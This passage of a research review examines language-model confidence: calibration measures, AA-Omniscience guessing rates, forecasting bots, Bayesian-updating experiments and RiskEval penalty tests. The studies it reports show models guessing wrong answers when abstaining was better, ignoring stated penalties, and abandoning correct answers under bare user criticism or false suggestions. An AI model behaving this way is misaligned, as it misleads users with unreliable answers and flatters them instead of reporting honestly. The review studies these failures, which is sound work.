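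The way researchers ask for confidence matters at least as much for these models. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli also examined a test in which models could keep or withdraw each answer. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95 percent of its correct answers, while the reasoning version of Qwen3 Next 80B kept 26 of its 27 wrong answers. Neither model's choices would help a user decide which answers to trust. When the same two models stated their confidence as a number on MMLU, their AUROCs were 0.77 and 0.75, both above the average for the 33 models.

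Across 20 models, performance on one test was almost uncorrelated with performance on the other (−0.07). The two tests used different questions, which may partly explain this. But a result from one way of asking is not enough to show whether a model recognises its errors.

### Stated and token-probability confidence on the same questions

In Cacioli's trivia study, models' stated confidence barely tracked their token probabilities, which accounted for about 6 percent of its variation in the median model. Stated confidence varied so little that there wasn't much to predict, but if it were a report of the token probabilities, it should have varied with them.

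Token probabilities can also identify errors better than stated confidence does. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the two on 1,000 trivia questions with Gemma 3 4B, which answered 57 percent correctly. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance, while a measure of how widely its probabilities were spread over possible first tokens had an AUROC of 0.70. The model's output layer therefore held information about its errors that was mostly missing from its stated confidence.

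In another comparison, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked six models about each of the four options in MMLU questions, instead of only the option the model had chosen. The table gives the average ECE across the six models.

| Method | Base models | Post-trained models in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| P(True), a token probability | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Verbal classes | 0.34 | 0.50 |

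Three of the four options are always wrong, so a model that rates every option as probably correct does very badly on this test. If it gave each option a confidence of 86 percent, its error would be 0.61, the same as the average for post-trained models' stated percentages.

Post-training clearly makes stated confidence less well calibrated, but the base models' stated percentages already had an error of 0.39, which counts against the researchers' conclusion that post-training is the root cause. In the ordinary text that base models learn from, a percentage after an answer isn't necessarily a careful estimate of whether the answer is right.

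These results look like the reverse of Tian's, but the two aren't directly comparable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used newer models and included options the models would have rejected. P(True) also differs from the probability a model gives to its own answer. It seems safest to say that neither kind of confidence is always better.

All of these comparisons use open models, most of them small. Many providers of the strongest models don't release token probabilities. Opus 4.6's stated confidence is much more informative than Gemma 3 4B's, so the advantage of token probabilities may not carry over to models as strong as Opus 4.6.

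### Kinds of question and averages

A model can be well calibrated without being able to judge its individual answers. Suppose a test contains 100 questions about capital cities and 100 about the birthdays of obscure people, and a model gets 95 of the capitals and 15 of the birthdays right. If it states 95 percent confidence on every capital and 15 percent on every birthday, it is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.90. But it has only distinguished between two kinds of question. AUROC for the capitals alone is 0.5, because the five wrong answers have the same stated confidence as the 95 correct ones.

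Recognising hard kinds of question is useful, and people do it too. A quiz contestant who knows she is bad at remembering birthdays has good reason to be unsure about the next one. But recognising a hard kind of question is much less than having a credence that reflects the evidence for a particular answer.

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would know an answer, but raised a similar doubt, that the models might instead have learned how hard questions are in general. Cacioli's trivia results fit this possibility. Averaged over the seven models, stated confidence was higher on questions the models found easier, with a correlation of 0.50. But the same correlation would appear if each model were judging its own answers, because models tend to fail on the same hard questions. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare stated confidence in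 right and wrong answers to questions of the same kind and difficulty.

Calibration also depends on the mix of questions. *ConfidenceBench* has four categories of 50 questions each. One consists of questions that only someone who was present could answer, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on these and very overconfident on questions about spatial scenes and exact words in books. If the test had more questions of the first kind and fewer about books, the model's average confidence would be closer to its average success rate, even though its answers to each kind of question would be the same.

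The effect can be large even within one subject. In the study by Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B answered 76 percent of GSM8K problems correctly and had an ECE of 0.22. On GSM-Hard, which has similar problems with larger numbers, it answered 35 percent correctly and had an ECE of 0.59. A test with equal numbers of problems from both sets would give an ECE of about 0.40, and its designers could move that figure close to 0.22 or 0.59 by changing the proportions.

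## Public tests of how often deployed models guess

Most calibration studies make a model answer every question. People using a chatbot would often rather it abstain than guess, but an ordinary accuracy score doesn't show how often it abstains. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right scores 60 percent whether it answers the other 40 wrongly or abstains on them. Tests that count wrong answers and abstentions separately measure how readily a model guesses.

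### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models as companies release them, runs one such test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the firm tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

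The models have no search tools. The firm instructs them to give only the answer, or to say so if they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Another language model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. On a question about coal coke, for example, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the scoring rule described earlier with a 1-point penalty, which puts the answer threshold at 0.5. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate":

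wrong answers / (wrong answers + partially correct answers + abstentions).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that weren't correct, including those where the model declined to answer. A rate of 59 percent therefore doesn't mean 59 percent of the model's answers are false.

Only a definite answer counts as an attempt. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, a model is asked who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. It replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader should mark this as not attempted, even though Ginet is the right answer and "Goldman or Ginet" would be a reasonable guess by Dorst and Mandelkern's standards.

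### Results from autumn 2026

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Scores have since risen a great deal, and in October 2026 the firm introduced version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, this version has 3,000 questions, and each model answers them once.

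Rates from the two versions of the test aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's model had a rate of 15 percent on the old questions, but its rate on the new ones was 4 percent.

The newest OpenAI models guess much more often than Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports guessing rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

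Claude Fable 5.2 has the most right answers on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79 percent and a score of 67 at maximum effort. The difference between these figures means that it got about 12 percent of the questions wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of about 57 percent. Because the published figures are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 51 to 63 percent.

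The same arithmetic gives approximate results per 100 questions for four of the models:

| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65 | 17 | 18 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |

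Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, 12 against 17. Its rate is higher because there were only 21 questions that it didn't answer correctly, and the 12 wrong answers are a large share of those. GPT-6.2 Astra also has both a high hallucination rate and wide knowledge, with accuracy second only to Fable 5.2's.

Which model is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a 1-point penalty, Fable 5.2 leads easily. Its advantage over Carbon disappears when the penalty reaches about 3 points. With a penalty of 9 points, Argon would score 30, Carbon 13, Fable 5.2 −29 and Opus 5.5 −88. These calculations assume that the models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty. Researchers have to test that assumption by telling the models what the penalty is.

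### What a high rate shows

A model can answer a question even when it is very unsure, as a quiz contestant does, so a high rate does not show that the model is sure of its false answers.

Suppose two models have the same knowledge. On a test of 100 questions, each is certain to be right on 50, has a 0.6 chance of being right on each of another 40, and has a 0.1 chance on each of the last 10. One model answers whenever its chance is above 0.5. It gets 74 right and 16 wrong and abstains on 10, so its hallucination rate is 16/26, or 62 percent. The other answers only when it is certain to be right. It gets 50 right and none wrong and abstains on 50, so its hallucination rate is zero.

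The model that guesses has more right answers, the higher rate, and the better score, 58 against 50. But the two models differ only in their policy about when to answer. Both could truthfully state 60 percent confidence in each of the 40 doubtful answers.

A model in the real test can't work out the best policy, because the firm tells it that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong but not how large the penalty is. Answering with a 0.4 chance of being right loses points on average, but the instructions don't rule it out.

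Changes between successive models also suggest that the rate largely reflects a policy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for its GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly.

Google's models are a clearer case because their accuracy hardly changed. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88 percent when Artificial Analysis (2025) first tested it. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate fell by 38 percentage points with the next version. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, accuracy went from 56 to 55 percent. Together, these changes amount to about 16 fewer wrong answers and one fewer right answer per 100 questions.

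If Gemini 3.1 Pro had given the same answers as its predecessor but withheld 17 of them at random, it would have lost about ten right answers. It lost one, so it seems to have abstained mainly where its answer would have been wrong, which requires some information about which answers are weak. The comparison isn't controlled, since the newer model may also have learned facts that made up for right answers it withheld. But if the older model had similar information about which of its answers were weak, many of its errors were guesses it could have withheld.

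The rate also depends on how accurate a model's guesses are, so if two models guess equally often, the less accurate one has the higher rate. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions they are unsure about and abstain on the other 50. If one gets half of its guesses right, it has 25 wrong answers and a rate of 25 out of 75, or 33 percent. If the other gets a tenth right, it has 45 wrong answers and a rate of 45 out of 95, or 47 percent.

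A low rate also doesn't mean that a model knows much. On an older version of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 percent. The rate may depend on how much a model reasons, too. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4 percent at medium effort and 11 percent at high effort.

Overconfidence can still contribute to a high rate. GPT-5.6 Sol is a likely example, since its high-confidence answers were wrong too often in the study described earlier. But AA-Omniscience can't separate overconfidence from willingness to guess, because it doesn't collect a confidence for each answer. Separating them would require asking for one and checking whether the wrong answers had high or low confidence.

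Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for other measures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2 percent, then 2 percent a few hours later. Artificial Analysis' figure for the same model was 51 percent, which is too far from either of OpenAI's figures to be an estimate of the same thing.

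### What readers make of an answer

A guess does less harm if the reader can recognise it as one. In the table above, about 96 percent of Argon's definite answers are right, compared with 79 percent of Opus 5.5's, but a bare name or date looks the same from either model. Explanations may not help readers spot a guess. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people's judgments came closer to that confidence and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

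### Forecasting

AA-Omniscience tests models on facts that may have been in their training data. A model can't have memorised the answer to a question about an event that hasn't happened yet, though it may have learned how often similar events occur. Metaculus, an organisation that runs forecasting tournaments, compares AI bots with professional forecasters in a series called FutureEval. In spring 2026, Metaculus had 173 bots forecast the answers to 297 questions.

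The forecasters give probabilities, and Metaculus scores them with logarithms. When it compares two teams, the score for a question is

100 × ln(*p*/*q*),

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the teams gave to what actually happened. Suppose the professionals give an event a probability of 0.8 and the bots give it 0.6. If the event happens, the professionals gain 29 points on the bots. If it doesn't, they lose 69, because they gave only 0.2 to the actual outcome and the bots gave 0.4. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question can say 50 percent, which takes the place of abstaining.

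*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, the lead a team would get by giving the actual outcome a probability of 50.13 percent when its opponents gave it 50 percent. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that it was 20 points, equivalent to 61 percent against 50.

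Small score differences in these tournaments are weak evidence that one bot forecasts better than another. In the spring round, the confidence intervals for the top ten bots' average scores were about 8.5 points wide, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

Results from another test, ForecastBench, suggest the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with people who have excellent forecasting records. But the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation.

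These results are good evidence that AI systems can produce useful probabilities about things they can't have memorised. They are weaker evidence about the confidence that a language model states by itself, because the bots are systems built around models. In an earlier round, the simple bots that Metaculus built searched the internet once, ran the same prompt five times and combined the five forecasts. One of them came second, so a good model needs only simple software around it to do well. Still, Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good surrounding software helps as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Winning bots used an average of 1.7 research sources, compared with 1.0 for the others, so some of their advantage may come from finding more evidence.

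Most winners also adjust the model's forecasts by correcting for miscalibration and setting upper and lower limits. The limits protect a bot from rare, large losses under logarithmic scoring. If an event happens, a forecast of 99.9 percent scores only about 1 point more than one of 99 percent, but if it doesn't happen, the 99.9 percent forecast scores 230 points less. A bot with these corrections can give well-calibrated forecasts even if its model is overconfident.

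## Experiments that change the evidence

Researchers keep a question fixed, add or remove evidence, and check whether a model's answer and confidence move in the right direction and by the right amount. These experiments test whether the model would have given a different forecast if the news had been different, which calibration alone doesn't show.

### How far confidence should move

Bayes' rule gives the right amount. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. New evidence multiplies the odds:

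odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if the answer is right) / P(evidence if it is wrong).

The quiz contestant gives B a credence of 0.6, so her odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Suppose she gets a clue that is three times as likely to appear if B is right as if it is wrong. Her odds should triple to 4.5, which makes her credence 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. She would underreact if she moved only to 0.65 and overreact if she moved to 0.95. A clue that is equally likely either way multiplies her odds by 1, so her credence should stay at 0.6.

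The rule applies to one fixed answer, not to whichever answer she gives next. Nobody knows the ratio for most real evidence, so each experiment needs a way to set it.

### Tests against Bayes' rule

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, use the models' own probabilities to calculate how much new evidence should change the odds. In one example, they compare the probabilities a base model gives to Jane Austen and William Shakespeare as completions of "My favourite author is", before and after adding that the speaker prefers reading social observers. They also measure the probability the model gives that remark after each name. If the remark is three times as likely after Austen, it should triple the odds of Austen against Shakespeare.

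They made 6,460 such comparisons for models from five families, with up to about 15 billion parameters. In the ten models they describe in detail, the odds moved in the right direction 64 to 76 percent of the time, but usually by too little. On a logarithmic scale, the fitted slope of actual against expected changes was between 0.30 and 0.48, where 1 would be perfect. With slopes like these, the contestant's clue would raise her credence from 0.6 to between 0.67 and 0.72. Larger models generally did better.

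Part of the shortfall could be a statistical artefact, because noise in the expected changes flattens a fitted line. The test also checks only whether a model is consistent with itself, so a model with mistaken ideas about Austen's readers could pass it.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using a task simple enough that they could calculate the right update exactly. A model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, who then reveals which one they wanted. The user has one of 624 possible sets of fixed preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. A Bayesian program starts by treating all 624 as equally likely and rules out those that don't fit the user's choices. It recommends the right flight 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five.

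The language models learned much less. Gemma 2 9B was right 37 percent of the time after one round and after five, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Over the same rounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45 to 51 percent, and Llama 3 70B, which improved the most of the models, went from 45 to 58 percent. Human participants went from 39 to 47 percent. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

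A model can also answer well without learning from the evidence. When real people chose the flights, the models did well after a single round because most people have predictable preferences, such as for low prices, but the models didn't improve with further rounds. Qiu and colleagues also asked the models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, and calculated the best flight from those ratings. This generally worked better than asking the models for a recommendation, so their recommendations didn't use everything they had picked up about the user.

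Training greatly improved Gemma 2 9B's accuracy. After five rounds, the model was right 76 percent of the time if it had been trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations and 61 percent if it had been trained on the users' actual choices, even though the program's recommendations were often wrong. Training on the program's recommendations also raised accuracy from 37 to 66 percent on hotels and from 54 to 73 percent on web shopping, though the training data included neither.

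Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, tested the trained Gemma models further. Changing the order of the user's earlier choices made no significant difference, as Bayes' rule requires. The model trained on the program's recommendations agreed with it 84 percent of the time, and the one trained on users' choices 69 percent. The first model's errors were also more sensible. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52 percent to the program's second choice and 17 percent to its third. These conversations lasted only five rounds, but in strategic games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates fitted Bayes' rule less well as play continued.

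### Clues and empty turns

A model's confidence might rise during a conversation simply because the conversation is getting longer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with guessing games in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*. In one game, the model has to name a city from clues, for example that it is inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia. The researchers replaced a real clue with an empty exchange, such as "Is this a valid hint?" and "Yes." This exchange gives no information about the city, so it should not change the model's confidence.

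P(True) is the probability a model gives, when asked, that its answer is true. For Qwen2.5-72B, it rose from 52 to 81 percent after a real clue and from 52 to 67 percent after an empty exchange, so about half of the rise occurred without any new information. Stated confidence was erratic, and in Qwen2.5-7B it fell by 9 points after a real clue.

Zhang and colleagues prefer their own measure, in which they ask the model whether the clues so far are sufficient to single out its answer. In Llama 3.1 70B, this measure rose from 14 to 28 percent after a real clue and fell from 14 to 3 percent after an empty exchange. It should have stayed at 14 percent after the empty exchange, because the earlier clues still supported the answer as well as before. Zhang and colleagues instead count the fall in the measure's favour, as a penalty for useless turns.

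A real clue can also count against the city a model has just named. Confidence in the correct city usually rose more steadily than confidence in the current guess. For Qwen2.5-72B's stated confidence, the rank correlation with the number of clues was 0.74 for the correct city and 0.53 for the current guess.

### Advice for and against an answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, set the strength of the evidence by telling the model how reliable its source was. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received advice from a fictitious second model, which had a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent and agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. The researchers measured Gemma's confidence in its first choice from token probabilities and adjusted that confidence to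 be well calibrated.

Suppose the model gives its choice a confidence of 0.8, and an adviser that is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. The odds that the choice is right fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7, which is a confidence of 0.63. The model should be less sure but keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues also hid the model's first answer from it, which is impossible with people. In this condition, Gemma overreacted to disagreement. When the adviser was 70 percent accurate, Gemma switched answers more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 0.96. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount. When the adviser gave no answer, average confidence was almost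 exactly right, so asking twice did not cause the error.

Gemma favored its first answer too strongly when that answer was visible. If the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never switched, and its confidence was 0.21 too high on average. It switched after opposing advice 39 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent when its first answer was hidden. This bias disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, which agrees with the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own.

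When Gemma's answer was visible and an adviser disagreed, as in an ordinary chat, its confidence was only 0.09 too high on average. Two large errors offset each other, so the small average doesn't show that Gemma updated reasonably. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o made both errors too. A small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all.

### Documents that help, distract or mislead

Many chatbots search for documents before they answer. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two others. The extra passages were irrelevant, were related to the question but unhelpful, or supported a false answer.

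In the two 8-billion-parameter models examined closely, irrelevant passages raised average stated confidence and made it worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. When the extra passages supported a false answer, average confidence stayed about the same as with the good passage alone, and calibration became much worse. Confidence should have fallen, because a question with one passage supporting one answer and two supporting another is less settled than a question with a single unopposed passage.

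Liu and colleagues argue that a model should fall back on its own knowledge when documents conflict. That may be a useful safeguard, but following the evidence doesn't require it. A person who believes a false entry in a good encyclopedia has responded sensibly to her evidence. A model that gives a wrong answer after reading a false document may have done the same, so the unchanged confidence is the clearer failure.

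Relevant documents don't always increase confidence either. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) looked at questions that three large open models answered correctly both with and without documents. Relevant documents significantly raised the average log-probability of the response's tokens in seven of twelve combinations of model and question set.

The largest benefit appears in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), where models assigned scientific claims to confidence categories. Searching online raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 49 to 89 percent. In some cases, the search may have turned up the correct category, so the model would not have needed to weigh any evidence.

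### *Not One Belief*

A user who says "No, it's Paris" both criticises the model's answer and supplies another. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the two and tracked several confidence signals through the same conversations. The main experiments used open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and short factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. The user then sent one of several messages.

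| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Agreement | 2 | 8 |
| Criticism only | 12 | 71 |
| Right answer only | 57 | 10 |
| Criticism and the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| False answer only | 1 | 77 |
| Criticism and a false answer | 0 | 30 |

Supplying an answer had by far the largest directed effect. When the user only named an answer, the model corrected 70 percent of its errors if that answer was right and abandoned 65 percent of its right answers if it was false. If the model had weighed the suggestions against what it knew, it should have changed its answer much less often when it had been right. Simple deference to criticism doesn't explain the results either, since the model abandoned fewer right answers when the user added criticism to the false suggestion.

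The pattern held across models. In every full-sized comparison that Tran kept, naming the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did.

Tran measured stated confidence, length-adjusted token-probability confidence, P(True) and the output of a probe. The probe is a simple classifier that Tran fitted to the model's internal activity to predict whether its first answers were right, and did not refit afterwards. The next table gives the average change in each signal for Qwen2.5-7B. Each signal refers to the model's answer at the time of measurement, which may differ from its first answer.

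| User's second message | Stated confidence | Token-probability confidence | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agreement | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Criticism and a false answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Criticism and the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell after all four user messages, on all six question sets. It fell even when the user agreed, or when the user gave the right answer and accuracy rose from 60 to 85 percent. Tran concludes that it moved with the number of turns and not with the evidence. No other model family showed this pattern, and Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four messages.

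P(True) changed mainly in response to contradiction. When Qwen2.5-7B abandoned a right answer after criticism and a false suggestion, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average, so by this measure the new answer was almost certainly false. P(True) also separated right answers from wrong ones as well after the user's message (AUROC 0.86) as before it (0.85). When the model switched to a wrong answer, it seems to have given in to the user without being persuaded.

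The probe's output rose by 0.38 on wrong answers that the model kept when asked again, so it tracked whether the model kept an answer more than whether the answer was true. But this result replicated on new questions only for Qwen2.5-7B, with some support from Llama 3 8B.

Tran then tried to correct the 81 errors, all of which had remained after one request to answer again. Asking again, up to the fifth turn, corrected two, and starting a new chat corrected none. When the model had the option to abstain, it did so on 94 percent of these questions, but also on 62 percent of those it had been getting right. Naming the right answer corrected 75 to 95 percent of the errors, depending on the wording.

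Real documents had much the same effect. Across four models, a retrieved sentence that contained the answer corrected 67 to 76 percent of persistent errors, while one without it corrected 2 to 12 percent. Sentences without the answer also introduced errors, and in one model they cut accuracy on previously correct answers from 100 to 30 percent. Evidence often supports an answer without naming it, as the clues about the city did, so a model that relies on the answer appearing in the text misses much of the evidence a document can provide.

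Tran argues that the four signals can't all be estimates of a single underlying confidence. That seems right for these models, but one signal could still be a good estimate while the others are poor, and P(True) did best here. The models are also small, and in Smolin and Wilder's experiments, stated probabilities and decisions agreed much better in strong models than in weak ones.

Most of the analysis is exploratory. Before the experiment, Tran predicted that stated confidence would rise when a user argued for a false answer, but it fell. For the later correction experiments, Tran set a threshold in advance of correcting 15 percent of persistent errors. No message without an answer reached it, although one message to Llama 3 8B barely did under an alternative grading method.

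### Evidence and social pressure

Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 71 of its 119 right answers when told "I think that's wrong," which gives no reason and no alternative answer. "Are you sure?" has even less content. If such messages carry little information, a large drop in confidence after one is a failure to track the evidence.

A user's doubt can be evidence that an answer is wrong, because the user may know the subject and people probably question wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose users challenge 60 percent of wrong answers and 30 percent of right ones. A challenge then halves the odds that an answer is right, so a model that was 0.8 confident should drop to 0.67 but still keep its answer. Abandoning it would make sense only if users were more than four times as likely to challenge a wrong answer as a right one.

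In Tran's experiment, the same criticism followed every answer, so it carried no information about which ones were wrong, but the model had no way to tell. Kumaran and colleagues removed this ambiguity by giving the model advice from an adviser whose accuracy was stated in the prompt. In a choice between two options, an adviser with 50 percent accuracy is no better than a coin toss. Yet when such an adviser disagreed with Gemma 3 12B and the model's first answer was hidden, it switched more often than not, unless its confidence had been above 0.77. It switched only about 12 percent of the time when the adviser gave no answer, so random variation explains little of this. The stated accuracy did have some effect, because the model switched more often when the adviser was more accurate.

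Another control is to send the same question and evidence with and without the pressure, as *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) does. In one example, a user writes that everyone in their research group holds a certain view and asks whether they are wrong to disagree. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of mentioning the group, but it doesn't show that the effect is irrational, because agreement among researchers is some evidence that they are right.

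*BASIL* (2025) deals with this by using the model's own estimates. The model gives a probability before seeing the new information, estimates how likely that information would be under each possibility, and gives a probability afterwards. The researchers calculate from the first two what the last should have been. A model that treats users as experts passes if its probability moves as far as its own estimates imply. But pressure might distort those estimates too.

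User pressure can also weaken the effect of good evidence. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that extra material from a scientific assessment usually improved answers to neutral questions, but did not reliably help when the user pushed for a different conclusion. Some models were easier to sway if the material mentioned gaps in the research but left out the assessment's stated confidence. Larger models in the same family were not consistently more resistant to pressure.

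A more direct test would be to send the model the same "are you sure?" message with two different explanations of why it was sent. In one, the user has the answer key and asks only when an answer is wrong. In the other, a program sends the message after every answer. The model's confidence in its answer should drop sharply in the first case and stay the same in the second.

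## Experiments that change the cost of a wrong answer

Changing only the penalty for a wrong answer is the most direct test of Owens's contrast between guessing and believing, because the penalty is not evidence about which answer is right. If a language model's answers are like guesses and its stated confidence is like a credence, a higher penalty should make it abstain more often without changing its stated confidence.

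### The answer threshold

When a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, the answer threshold is λ/(1 + λ), as in the earlier scoring example.

| Penalty λ | Answer threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

How quickly abstention should rise with the penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model's confidence is distributed. A model that is 95 percent confident in every answer should answer every question until the penalty reaches 19 points, and then abstain on all of them. A model whose confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 should abstain on half the questions at a penalty of 1 point and on 91 percent of them at 10 points. A constant abstention rate is therefore a failure only if the confidence threshold for answering has passed some of the model's confidence levels.

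Other scoring rules set the same threshold but require less arithmetic from the model. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer earns 1 − τ and a wrong one loses τ. Answering with probability *c* of being right therefore scores *c* − τ on average, so the threshold is τ. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit for abstaining and nothing for an error. Credit of 0.75 for abstaining sets the same threshold as a 3-point penalty for an error, because both make answering worthwhile only above 75 percent.

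### RiskEval

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, with a method called RiskEval. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science) and GSM8K (primary-school maths). Each prompt stated a penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, and asked for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence. The model could also reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt did not mention the threshold.

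Average stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, which is how a credence should behave. But the abstention rate hardly changed either, even at penalties that made abstaining the best choice for most questions.

To compare scores across penalties, Wang and colleagues divide them by 1 + λ. A model that answers every question then scores its accuracy minus the threshold, and a model that always abstains scores zero. The table gives averages over penalties of 10 points or more, and the score each model would have had if it had answered only when its stated confidence was above the threshold.

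| Model and questions | Average stated confidence | Actual score | Score if it had followed its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.888 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-nano, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.506 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPQA Diamond | 0.945 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano, GPQA Diamond | 0.675 | −0.274 | 0.000 |

Gemini 3 Flash would have done better on Humanity's Last Exam by abstaining on every question. Abstaining only when its stated confidence was too low to justify answering would have removed about two thirds of its losses. The rest came from overconfidence, since it would still have given the many wrong answers in which it stated high confidence.

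On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5-nano's average confidence was 0.675, far below the lowest threshold of 0.91, so it should have abstained on nearly every question. Yet its decisions agreed with its stated confidence on only 0.5 percent of them. Overconfidence doesn't explain this result, because the model's average confidence was low and its calibration error was only 0.09.

On GSM8K, where most answers were right, following stated confidence made little difference. GPT-5-nano would have scored slightly lower, because it was underconfident about these problems.

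The prompt asked for the models' "best answer", which may have discouraged them from abstaining. Wang and colleagues also tried telling the models to abstain if they were not confident enough, but this made almost no difference. The models still had to decide what counted as "enough", so the result doesn't show that they would ignore a threshold they were given.

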